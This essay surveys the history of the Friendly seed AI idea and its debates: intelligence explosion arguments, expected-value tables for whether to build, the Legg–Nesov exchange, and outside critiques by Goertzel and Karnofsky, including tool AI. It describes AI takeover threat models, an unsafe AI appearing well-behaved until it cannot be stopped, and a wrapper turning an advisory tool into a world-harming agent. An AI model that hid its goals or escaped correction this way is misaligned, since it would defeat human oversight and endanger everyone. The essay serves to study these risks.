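# Whether to build a self-improving Friendly AI, and how sure of its safety its builders should be

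## What a Friendly seed AI project is and what has to be decided

A Friendly seed AI project is a plan to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that redesigns itself until it far exceeds human ability, and whose goals are good for people and stay good through every redesign. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the terms "seed AI" and "Friendly AI". He at first hurried toward such a project, but later refused to start one. The hope is to create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, that would help eradicate diseases or avert nuclear war. If the design fails, the AI would use the same abilities for some other end, which may cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future or of its control over that future.

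### The intelligence explosion

The argument behind the project is older than Yudkowsky's work. The British statistician Irving John Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He favored building one because he thought human survival depended on doing so early. He also thought it more likely than not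 that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's reasoning establishes that the machine could take a first step beyond its human designers, but he did not show that further steps would follow. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest improvements come first and later ones are harder to find. Whether growth continues depends on the balance between the two. Suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, the total is only twice the first step, and if k is 0.9, it is ten times the first step. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth continues until it meets some outside limit. In a long exchange with the economist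 Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky compared this to a uranium pile, where adding more of the same metal can turn a pile that fizzles into one that sustains a chain reaction. He also conceded that he knew of no mathematics that would predict the course of self-improvement in numbers.

A seed AI can start well below human level, unlike the machine in Good's loop, which is already past it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which in turn designs a better one. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues that this differs in kind from human progress. Human knowledge grows faster and faster because knowing more makes learning easier, but the brain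 that does the learning has stayed roughly the same since modern humans appeared. When a seed AI improves itself, it also gets better at making improvements.

Yudkowsky wrote that human programmers would do nearly all the useful work in the early stages of a seed AI project, and that an unintelligent program could not make itself intelligent by rewriting its own code. He expected progress to accelerate sharply once the system could do AI theory as human researchers do, and he thought it would no longer need them from then on.

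"Friendly AI" refers to a system's behavior, whatever mechanism produces it. Yudkowsky defines it as actions that benefit and do not harm humans, taken by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, including one far more advanced than that. The last condition rules out safeguards that work only because the AI is not very clever or believes something false, since they will stop working as the AI improves. Yudkowsky also told designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

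The remaining task is to build a system that wants to stay Friendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI with good goals should likewise reject a change to its own code that would spoil them, if it can foresee the change's effects. Its foresight must be very reliable, because it may have to make a million changes in sequence without a catastrophic one. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goals, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63 percent. To keep the total near 1 percent, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred million.

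Ordinary testing cannot establish a figure that small, so Yudkowsky looked to proof. No one can prove how a plan will turn out in a complicated world. But the way a computer chip runs code is almost perfectly predictable, so he and his colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about what the AI is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself. In their example, inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, might show that it searched for winning positions but could not show that it would win.

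### Why a failure might be final

Engineers usually learn by building something, watching it break and building it again. Yudkowsky expected this method to fail when an AI first passed human level. He advised designers to assume that this first version must contain no unrecoverable error, even though forecasters in 2001 might assume that someone could always shut it down if it went wrong. He compared this with a bridge engineer, who plans for ten times the expected traffic even though the person forecasting toll revenue plans for half. The rule began as a safety margin, but Yudkowsky also thought a very fast rise in intelligence was most likely.

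The first of two separate reasons for the rule is the AI's power. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that a superintelligent AI could be deadly without malice, since people depend on energy and materials that it might use for something else. If it is much more capable than people are, they cannot take those resources back, or switch it off and correct the mistake.

The second concerns evidence. Builders can and should experiment on weaker systems, but an unsafe AI might behave well for as long as people could still destroy it. Some faults would then appear only in a system too powerful to stop. Yudkowsky returned to this problem in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which issued the early papers. He defines the "first critical try" as the first time anyone runs a system so capable that it would kill everyone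 if it were misaligned. He thinks the problem could be solved, and that with unlimited retries people would find out within a century which ideas work.

Both reasons for expecting a single, final attempt weaken if progress is gradual and many groups share in it. Hanson argued that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, so a single team with a few key ideas would not outrun the rest of the world. If so, a faulty AI would exist alongside others of similar ability, and people might contain the damage and learn from it.

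The project has changed since Yudkowsky first described it. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines a seed AI as a program that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Developers of advanced AI now choose a design, a body of data and a way of scoring the output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well. Nobody writes the system's behavior line by line. (Good, who expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", was closer on this point.) It is harder to tell what the system is trying to do from those numbers than from a chess program's code, so there is less hope of guaranteeing its motives by inspection. Safety training must also take place where a failure is harmless and still work where a failure would do harm. Self-improvement now happens through AI research, in which an AI writes code, tests training methods and helps to produce its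 successor. AI systems already do part of this work under human direction. This can count as recursive self-improvement even if no AI edits itself, and the builders must then make sure that good goals pass from each system to the next.

### Whether to proceed, and how sure to be

Anyone considering such a project has to decide whether to go ahead and how sure of its safety the builders must be before they do. People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the other. Someone may favor building a Friendly AI eventually but reject every current design as too dangerous. Someone else may think a particular design is very probably safe but oppose building it yet because a few more years of work would make it safer.

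Confidence in a system's safety can mean the probability that the system is safe. It can also mean how well founded that probability is, meaning what evidence supports it and how far new evidence could move it. Yudkowsky made a related distinction in 2001, when he described perfect software as software that is reliable and that its designers know is reliable, for reasons they could easily explain to non-programmers.

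An imagined case shows why the second sense matters to the decision. Two teams each estimate a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The first has checked its design exhaustively, and its remaining risk comes from random hardware failure, at a rate it has measured and cannot reduce. The second thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its theory contains a fatal flaw, and expects to find out with a year of checking. Waiting a year would gain the first team nothing, but the second could use the time to remove nearly all of its risk.

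A weakly founded figure may also be wrong in a way that no one has thought to check. Model error is the possibility that the argument or calculation behind a risk estimate is mistaken. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, the one-in-a-billion figure is of very little use to a decision-maker.

The standard in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* involves both senses. He asks for "justifiable cause to believe" that a sufficiently useful AI will not kill literally everyone, and says he is not asking for mathematical proof or absolute certainty.

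### What the risk has to be compared with

A probability of catastrophe does not settle whether to proceed, because holding back has consequences too. The comparison needs four quantities. Let p be the probability that going ahead ends in catastrophe, S the value of the future if the project succeeds, C the value if catastrophe follows, and A the value of what would really happen if the project held back. Going ahead has the higher expected value when

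(1 − p) × S + p × C > A

The two sides are equal when p is (S − A) ÷ (S − C), which is the break-even risk. Going ahead has a higher expected value than holding back only if p is below this level.

Most of the difficulty is in A. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, so that each additional point of A lowers the break-even risk by one percentage point. In the rows below, only the alternative changes, while the project's design stays the same.

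| What happens if the project holds back | Value of that alternative | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and life goes on much as it is | 60 | 40% |
| The same team waits, after which success is worth 95 and the risk is 4% | 91.2 | 8.8% |
| A rival builds at once, with a 50% risk and the same value if it succeeds | 50 | 50% |

A project with a 20 percent risk would look worthwhile compared with never building or with letting the reckless rival build, but clearly wrong compared with waiting. But if there is a 30 percent chance that the rival builds while the careful team waits, the value of waiting drops to about 79 and the break-even risk rises to about 21 percent, which is enough to make building the better choice. Much of the disagreement about whether to build is therefore disagreement about what other people will do.

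Launching has to be compared with the best option that is actually open. If the team can wait safely, showing that launching beats never building does not justify a risky launch. In his early writing, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the ability to build objects to atomic specifications, to produce weapons that could destroy the world, and he called it the "deadline" for AI. He thought developing AI was a risk, but a better one than the alternative. In *AGI Ruin* the pressure comes from other developers. He writes that two years after the leader can build a world-destroying AI, five others will be able to as well. If either forecast is wrong, A is wrong, and so is the break-even risk.

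Even if calculated correctly, the break-even risk is only an upper limit on acceptable risk. A project with a risk just below it offers almost no expected gain over holding back. The formula also assumes that a large enough benefit can compensate for any chance of disaster, which many people deny when everyone's life is at stake. A society could accept the arithmetic and still set a much lower risk threshold (the combination of probability and harm above which an activity may not go ahead). It would have more reason to do so if the estimate of p were poorly founded.

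The values S, C and A also depend on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now count. Delay is then a serious loss, since some of them will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, and extinction would cut short the lives of everyone now alive. On an impersonal view, people who may live later also count, whoever they turn out to be. Extinction is then also the loss of every future generation, and a delay of some decades can be worth accepting for even a modest reduction in the risk.

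## Yudkowsky's own project: from hurrying to refusing to start

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI as fast as possible, because he expected humanity to destroy itself if nobody did. He argued for this on the Extropians mailing list, an early internet forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. Another member, den Otter (1999), quoted his estimates in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superintelligent, but he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. His earliest date for the war was 2003, and his most optimistic date for his own project, Elisson, was 2006.

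### The argument for speed

Yudkowsky recognized only two stable outcomes in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999). Either people create an intelligence greater than their own, which he called the Singularity, or someone eventually destroys the planet. On this view, each year without a superintelligence was another year in which someone could destroy the planet first.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) turned this into a schedule. Yudkowsky thought that at the current pace, nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by about 2010, AI would arrive around 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) would arrive around 2040. He considered uploading too far off to come before nanotechnology, but thought extra effort could bring AI forward by ten years, so he set 2010 as the target and said 2005 would be better. In case nanotechnology still came first, he proposed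 designing space stations in advance so that some people would survive and eventually build an AI.

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky compared actions by their expected value. In his example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 percent and 45 percent. If the Singularity is worth 100 and war is worth 0, the first action is better as long as futures with neither are worth less than about 33. Someone who gives humanity a 30 percent chance would value those futures at about 30, which makes the first action better by half a point. Yudkowsky would not have trusted so small a difference, because he worked only with rough magnitudes and thought this was the wrong method whenever a small change in the assumptions would change the advice.

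Yudkowsky thought the case for speed was much clearer. Den Otter saw any superintelligence other than himself as an unacceptable threat, and wanted to delay AI until people could upload themselves. In a reply also titled *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that a superintelligence might be benevolent, but self-replicating nanomachines that ate everything could not be. He also argued that delay would greatly raise the chance of a deadly war. He concluded that people should build a superintelligence as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

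In the break-even risk formula, this amounts to setting A, the value of holding back, close to C, the value of catastrophe. The break-even risk is then close to 100 percent, so almost any project passes. Den Otter called the plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: IA vs. AI* that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to slow the Singularity.

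But even a very high chance of war does not justify skipping safety work. Suppose Yudkowsky's 70 percent risk were spread evenly over the 21 years from 1999 to 2020. The risk would be about 5.6 percent a year, so a year's delay would remove about 5.6 percent of humanity's remaining chance of a good outcome. If the AI had a 50 percent chance of being benevolent, a year of work that raised this to 53 percent would offset the loss. The argument for maximum speed therefore also has to assume that a year of safety work would achieve less than that.

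Yudkowsky made this assumption because he thought a superintelligence would turn out well by itself. *The Plan to Singularity* defines success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human being with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and sets no condition on that being's goals. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he wrote that he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

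The dates were also wrong. No nanotechnological war had happened by 2015 or has happened since. Humanity's survival does not refute a forecast that gave it a 30 percent chance, but the weapons have not been built either. *Singularity, part 4*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, puts working nanomachinery at 2030 or even 2040 unless someone funds a major effort. No superintelligence had appeared by 2020, but AI has since advanced much further than nanotechnology, the reverse of the order Yudkowsky feared. A team that had accepted a high risk of a hostile AI in 2005 to beat nanotechnology would have taken that risk needlessly.

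### When a project could go ahead in 2001

By June 2001 Yudkowsky thought that someone had to design an AI's good intentions. His *Creating Friendly AI* also described when a project could go ahead before its designers understood everything. Ideally, the AI would be so plainly trustworthy that people would send it into the future ahead of any human, even if they already had a working uploading machine. He proposed to check this with "wisdom tournaments", in which a version of the AI must make the right moral decisions with half its mind shut down, with false information, and with bugs the programmers have planted.

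He also allowed a launch below that level under a fallback condition he called navigational feasibility. The extra risk from launching today's AI instead of tomorrow's should be small relative to the extra risk that something else destroys the world in the meantime, such as a nanotechnological or biological war or somebody else's unfriendly AI. Suppose today's design has a 10 percent chance of failing, a year's work would cut this to 9 percent, and the year carries a 6 percent chance of some other catastrophe. The project could then launch today. If the year's work would instead cut the chance of failure to 4 percent, waiting would remove as much risk as it adds, and the project should hold back.

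This fallback sets no maximum acceptable risk. A design with a 60 percent chance of failing could satisfy it if other dangers were pressing and neither another year's work nor an uploaded human was likely to offer much improvement.

Yudkowsky could tolerate incomplete knowledge because he expected the AI to correct itself. He thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, but that an AI with the right structure would want to find and repair them. Such an AI might even start with a "nearly skeletal" set of good goals and fill in the rest on the way to superintelligence. The whole case for an early launch depended on getting that structure right, and he described his conclusions about it as recent and very tentative.

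He had several arguments against delay. Growing computing power makes an AI easier to build but does not supply the understanding needed to make it Friendly. The longer careful people waited, the greater the number of careless people who could build an AI. A ban would stop open projects while secret ones continued. He also expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time to its rivals. He warned that people who recoil from every risk may run into a larger one. If they have a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk, their total risk is 85.5 percent, compared with 20 percent if they accept a single risk of that size.

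The delays he did support were short. He wanted every self-improving program, even one too primitive to seem dangerous, to count its own improvements. If a system normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it should stop improving itself once it had made 50,000 that the programmers had not reviewed, and shut down at 51,000. The programmers could then catch up, but the pause had to be brief enough to give careless projects no real advantage. He thought a permanent pause would probably be impossible to justify.

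Yudkowsky wrote that nothing is perfectly safe, and that trying hard to build a Friendly AI was safer than not trying, waiting, or developing some other technology first. He thought one could ask designers only to make sure that no other strategy would do better. This standard is relative, so even a very dangerous project meets it if it is the best option available.

### Why he stopped

Yudkowsky gave up that standard within about a year and a half. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluding that, so far as the proposal was coherent enough to do anything, the AI would have killed everyone, including him. He had written no code for it, but this did not reassure him, because he had intended to build it and switch it on.

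Yudkowsky decided to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build the AI. This was hard to admit in his field, which respected people who had code or who said they needed only funding to start writing it. He found that colleagues had no category for someone who meant to build a general AI, knew what he did not understand, and was trying to work it out.

He also realized that he had never really believed the future could be lost. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had granted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and later that an AI might need to be made Friendly, but each time he still assumed that the Singularity would turn out well if people lived to see it.

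This changed his view of the racing argument, according to which a project that stops to work on safety will lose to one that does not care. He had once used the argument himself. Yudkowsky suspected that it persuaded AI researchers because they knew what it was like to be beaten by a competitor, while killing everyone by their own mistake did not seem real to them. He acknowledged that this was a guess about motives. Even if the guess is correct, the racing argument could still be right. He also replied that the best available project is not necessarily safe, because if all the designs are fatal, so is the best one.

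He made a similar point about his own earlier reasoning. He had claimed to allow for the chance of a fundamental mistake and had given careful reasons for accepting that risk, but those reasons would not have saved anyone if he had been mistaken. Taken alone, this proves little, because even a sensible gamble can be lost and people can die while they wait.

His better argument is that he could not have estimated the risk correctly, because he did not know how few of the possible designs would be safe. "If you do not know the rules, you cannot model the penalty of ignorance," he wrote. His ignorance made his design dangerous and also made the danger look small to him. Thinking harder about whether the risk was worth taking could not have helped, because he would have reasoned from the same mistaken assumptions.

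Yudkowsky decided that only one rule could have saved him in that state: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He compared proceeding without that knowledge to stepping where there might be a landmine because one has a clever argument for doing so. The rule protects people whose estimates of the risk are badly wrong, but anyone who follows it will turn down some designs that would have worked. Yudkowsky did not say how sure a builder has to be. One reader asked who would be qualified to check his work, and how he could be certain that the hardware would run it correctly.

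### The exchange with Legg and Nesov

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments under the post. He understood Yudkowsky to want an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so a project that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably not be the first to build a powerful AI.

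Yudkowsky answered that making an AI Friendly and building it were the same job, because the builders had to avoid the many designs that would not keep their goals. In 2001 he had expected Friendliness to be a small addition. On the lack of time, he told Legg, "You're not being graded on a curve." Having little time does not make the problem easier, and a team that runs out of time has failed even if every other team did worse.

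Legg replied that this did not help. Yudkowsky's group was small, was attempting a harder version of the problem than its rivals, and allowed itself fewer methods. If it could not finish first, it was unlikely to affect humanity's future. Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to dismissed the subject of safety. If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred a machine that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since that was the one likely to matter.

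Legg has been right so far about who would build the most capable systems. Yudkowsky's institute never built a seed AI, and today's leading systems come from companies that develop them while still working on safety. This doesn't show that Legg's strategy is good, because it matters little which current design comes first if none of them is safe.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, defended Yudkowsky but gave up part of the absolute rule. He wrote that if doom is otherwise 99.9 percent likely, people should use a plan known to have a 1 percent chance of success, which would raise the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Yudkowsky praised the comment and said he could have written it himself. So his refusal to proceed was not meant to apply when doom was otherwise almost certain.

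That exception looks much like Yudkowsky's argument in 1999, when he also thought humanity would probably die unless someone built an AI. But by a "known" chance, Nesov meant one that the builders could support from an understanding of how the AI works. In 1999 Yudkowsky had only a lack of proof that his AI would fail. Nesov also thought that a plan with a known 1 percent chance would be very rare, because a team that understood the problem well enough to reach 1 percent would more likely be able to reach 99 percent. He expected unforeseen events to reduce that figure somewhat. The exchange comes no closer than this to a figure for how sure the builders should be.

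Nesov explained why he expected so little middle ground by comparing a Friendly AI to a 150-bit secret key. If someone who knows 100 of the bits finds ten more at the last minute, the chance of guessing the rest rises about a thousandfold, but only from roughly one in a quadrillion to one in a trillion. If AI safety is like this, improving a half-understood design before launch does almost no good.

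Legg answered that people committed to Friendly AI theory would also die if somebody else launched an AI first. He asked for a case where one would not want to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible. Nesov replied that if the leading team let safety researchers in and waited until they had finished, its project would become a Friendly AI project, which was fine. But if the researchers had a month and no workable plan by the end of it, he would not say they had improved the odds.

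Another commenter, Yvain, asked when a careful team should stop doing research and build. If its AI is already more likely to be Friendly than a careless rival's, the team has reason to continue its research only until the last moment it can still win. Yudkowsky did not name such a moment. He hoped that careless rivals would never get far enough to build one, because he thought that people who understood enough to succeed would also see the danger and stop.

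Legg is a counterexample to half of this, since he took the danger seriously and still co-founded a company that set out to build general AI. A later commenter suggested that able people might continue because they are willing to take more risk with other people's lives, or because they work for an institution that presses them to go on.

### The two standards in numbers

A project can be judged solely by whether its own risk is low enough (an absolute standard) or by whether it lowers the total risk to humanity (a relative standard). Legg's argument relies on the relative standard, and whether it works depends on four quantities.

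Let p be the chance that a team's own AI causes a catastrophe if it comes first, q the same chance for the rival's AI, and s the chance that the team beats the rival. Let e be the extra risk from arriving sooner. A new competitor may cause everyone to hurry, which leaves less time for safety work, and may bring about an AI that nobody would otherwise have built for years. If the team stays out, the total risk is q. If it enters, the total risk is

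s × p + (1 − s) × q + e

Entering lowers the risk only when s × (q − p) is greater than e. The team must therefore be safer than its rival, have a good enough chance of winning, and not speed up the race too much.

The cases below use invented numbers, except for the last case, which is Nesov's. The absolute standard in the table forbids any project whose own risk is above 1 percent.

| Situation | p | q | s | e | Total risk if the team stays out | Total risk if it enters | Absolute standard | Relative standard |
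|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer team, reckless rival | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 50% | 47.5% | Stay out | Enter |
| The same, but entry speeds up the race more | 20% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 52.5% | Stay out | Stay out |
| Very safe team, nearly as safe a rival | 0.8% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.4% | Enter | Stay out |
| Near-certain doom, known 1% plan | 99% | 99.9% | 100% | 0% | 99.9% | 99% | Stay out | Enter |

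The two standards lead to opposite decisions in three of these cases, and the absolute standard is not always the more cautious one. It forbids a project that would make everyone slightly safer when the rival is reckless. When the rival is nearly safe, it allows a project that would make everyone less safe, because the newcomer would only start a race.

Yudkowsky and Legg could both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about p. Legg thinks that some attention to safety produces an AI that is somewhat less likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Nesov think that nearly every design fails unless its builders understand it thoroughly. If so, a team that merely tries harder might have a p of 99.8 percent against a rival's 99.9 percent. Even if the team were certain to win, entering would lower the risk by only a tenth of a point, which a small e would cancel. The team should then stay out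 under the relative standard too. Several commenters doubted that AI safety is pass or fail, and expected a range of better and worse futures. One cited a 2008 survey that put the risk of such a disaster before 2100 at 5 percent. If q is that low, beating the rival can lower the risk by at most 5 points, and the team again has little reason to hurry.

A team can also try to lower q without entering the race. In the first case, if sharing its safety research cut the rival's failure rate from 50 to 45 percent, the total risk would be 45 percent, compared with 47.5 percent if the team competed. Yudkowsky had planned something similar in 2001, when he hoped to employ a specialist who would help other AI projects and could sign their confidentiality agreements. Helping the leader also answers part of Legg's objection, since a group that does not finish first can still affect the outcome if the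 leader listens to it.

Carl Shulman, later a co-author of Yudkowsky's, accepted that a team may reasonably cut some precautions if doing so makes it sufficiently more likely to beat a more reckless rival. But he wrote that this racing argument goes wrong "when it is used in a biased fashion". Builders have obvious reasons to rate their own design above everyone else's, but if five teams each believe theirs is the safest, at least four are wrong.

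Modest errors of this kind can reverse the answer. Suppose the team in the first case believes that its own risk is 20 percent and its rival's is 50 percent, but the true figures are 40 and 45 percent. It enters the race expecting to lower the total risk from 50 to 47.5 percent, but actually raises it from 45 to 48.75 percent.

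## Outside reviews of the Friendly AI plan, 2010 to 2013

Builders tend to overrate their own designs, so a plan with these stakes needs outside reviewers. The Singularity Institute attracted several such reviewers once it began asking for support. It was still far from building an AI. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute's staff listed four full-time employees and described part of their work as preparing for a future Friendly AI team. The reviewers had no design to inspect, so they could only judge the institute's argument that AI is deadly by default and its hope of proving an AI safe before switching it on.

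### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's. The institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and for a time Goertzel held the title of director of research at the institute. Goertzel (2010) wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* after readers influenced by the institute attacked his project on his blog. One of them compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust.

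Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably harmless design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but not that it was highly likely to do so without such a design. He had found no clear argument for the Scary Idea in print, so he built one from what he had read and heard.

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
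|---|---|
| A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people. | Plausible but unproven. Great intelligence may tend to bring empathy with it. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into disregarding people. | Doubtful. Human values have changed through history, take many forms and seem fairly robust. |
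| Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself too fast for people to stop it. | Possible, at odds nobody can estimate well. It is very unlikely before an AGI has plainly matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that point should be gradual. |
| A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably Friendly would very probably produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist. | Unknown. The answer depends on features of the AGI that researchers will identify by experimenting with early systems. |

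Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows from these premises. The first premise has little force alone, because developers do not choose minds at random. It matters only if their best efforts come hardly closer to the target than a random choice would, and the claim about fragile values is meant to show this. His reply to that claim is weak, because values that survive changes among humans, who share the same kind of brain, may not survive an AI that pursues a slightly wrong version of them with great power. Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed the institute, gave the example of a future in which everything is right except that nobody is conscious, which he would call worthless.

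Goertzel's objection to the claim about takeoff has held up better. Developers have so far built many generations of increasingly capable systems, with time to study each.

He proposed that researchers build early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot servants, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and work toward a theory that fits the results. Humanity would then choose to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He expected advanced AGI to cure diseases and help people survive the dangers of other inventions, so he thought waiting for a proof would mean more deaths.

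Goertzel acknowledged that malicious people might misuse the early systems or rush from them to something superhuman. His plan also requires people to stop and choose at some point, but he did not say how they would recognize the last safe system. He also wrote that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress, which makes the pause he listed as an option implausible.

Goertzel came closest to setting a standard of safety in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). He and Pitt thought that no method was likely to guarantee Friendliness, but that developers could raise the odds until a new AI was "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. This is a modest and sensible research goal, but as a condition for launching a superintelligence, it would permit a 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

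The two sides still agreed on a good deal. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with points of agreement, including that AGI was likely within the century and that powerful technologies had put humanity on a risky course.

### Karnofsky's estimate of more than 90 percent

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, wrote in its *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, he explained that he would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but would not fund a project merely because the stakes were vast and he could not give it a probability of success low enough to rule it out. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that someone can be unsure of an exact probability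 and still be confident that it is above one in a million.

In 2011 Karnofsky discussed the question with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn gave a double-digit percentage chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone. He compared safety research to a dying patient's search for a cure. Karnofsky thought it was more like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. He also doubted that anyone could be confident enough in a heavily self-modified AGI, even if a team had designed it to stay Friendly and checked the design thoroughly.

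Karnofsky (2012) quantified this doubt in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He imagined that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AGI and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. The institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky estimated a more than 90 percent chance that switching this AGI on and letting it reshape the world would lead to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause.

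He listed several ways the plan could fail after such a review. The formal goal might not express what the programmers meant, or it might express what they meant and still be disastrous in a way they had not foreseen. The goal could also be sound but the AGI's picture of the world flawed, and the flaw might appear only after the AGI had greatly changed its surroundings. He based these concerns on his view that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

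In the same essay, Karnofsky also thought it over 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. This estimate is about whether the institute had correctly foreseen the problem, while his other estimate of over 90 percent is about what happens if someone launches such an AGI.

If success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, a launch with a 90 percent risk of catastrophe has an expected value of 10, and it makes sense only when every alternative is worth less. Karnofsky believed a much better alternative existed, so he considered the launch clearly wrong.

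Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, asked how anyone could know in advance that the best people would fail. He argued that human values are complicated, but that the complications are finite and people can learn them. He would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and wrong guesses carried no penalty. This doesn't address Karnofsky's scenario, in which the team gets a single launch and a wrong guess is fatal. Careful experts can also fail at a finite problem. One reader pointed out that attackers had recently broken into Chrome by chaining together 14 separate bugs. Yudkowsky's challenge still has some force, because an intuition about complex plans justifies serious worry much better than it justifies any particular probability of failure.

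### Tool AI

Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that gives advice and takes no action. He compared it to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed an AGI that would work the same way. It would work out what the user wants, predict the result of each possible action, score the results, and report the best action with an explanation of its likely effects. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky reasoned that if programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the second.

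Karnofsky thought such a tool would be far safer than even a carefully designed agent. It could also allow the trial and error that the Friendly AI plan lacked. People could ask it what an agent with a proposed goal would do, then revise the goal before building any agent.

Tallinn answered that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short "master program" that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and carries that step out. His example was a program that keeps querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He expected rival groups to add such programs and to ask their tools how to improve the tools' own code. Karnofsky expected owners to hold back until they were very confident that doing so was safe. He was more worried about a greedy owner who simply followed the tool's advice on how to take over the world.

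By the end, Tallinn had reduced the case to three claims: the first AGI would be a tool, its calculations would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that all three would hold. Karnofsky, who found this summary close enough to his view, thought it very likely that they would. Even if the claims were independent and each 80 percent likely, the chance that all three would hold would be only about 50 percent.

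Yudkowsky disputed that the reporting step is harmless. He argued that a program cannot examine every possible action, so its advice depends on which plans it can easily generate as well as on the user's goal. The reasons behind the advice may also be too long for anyone to follow. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of positions, and if a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, users would have to take the recommendation on trust.

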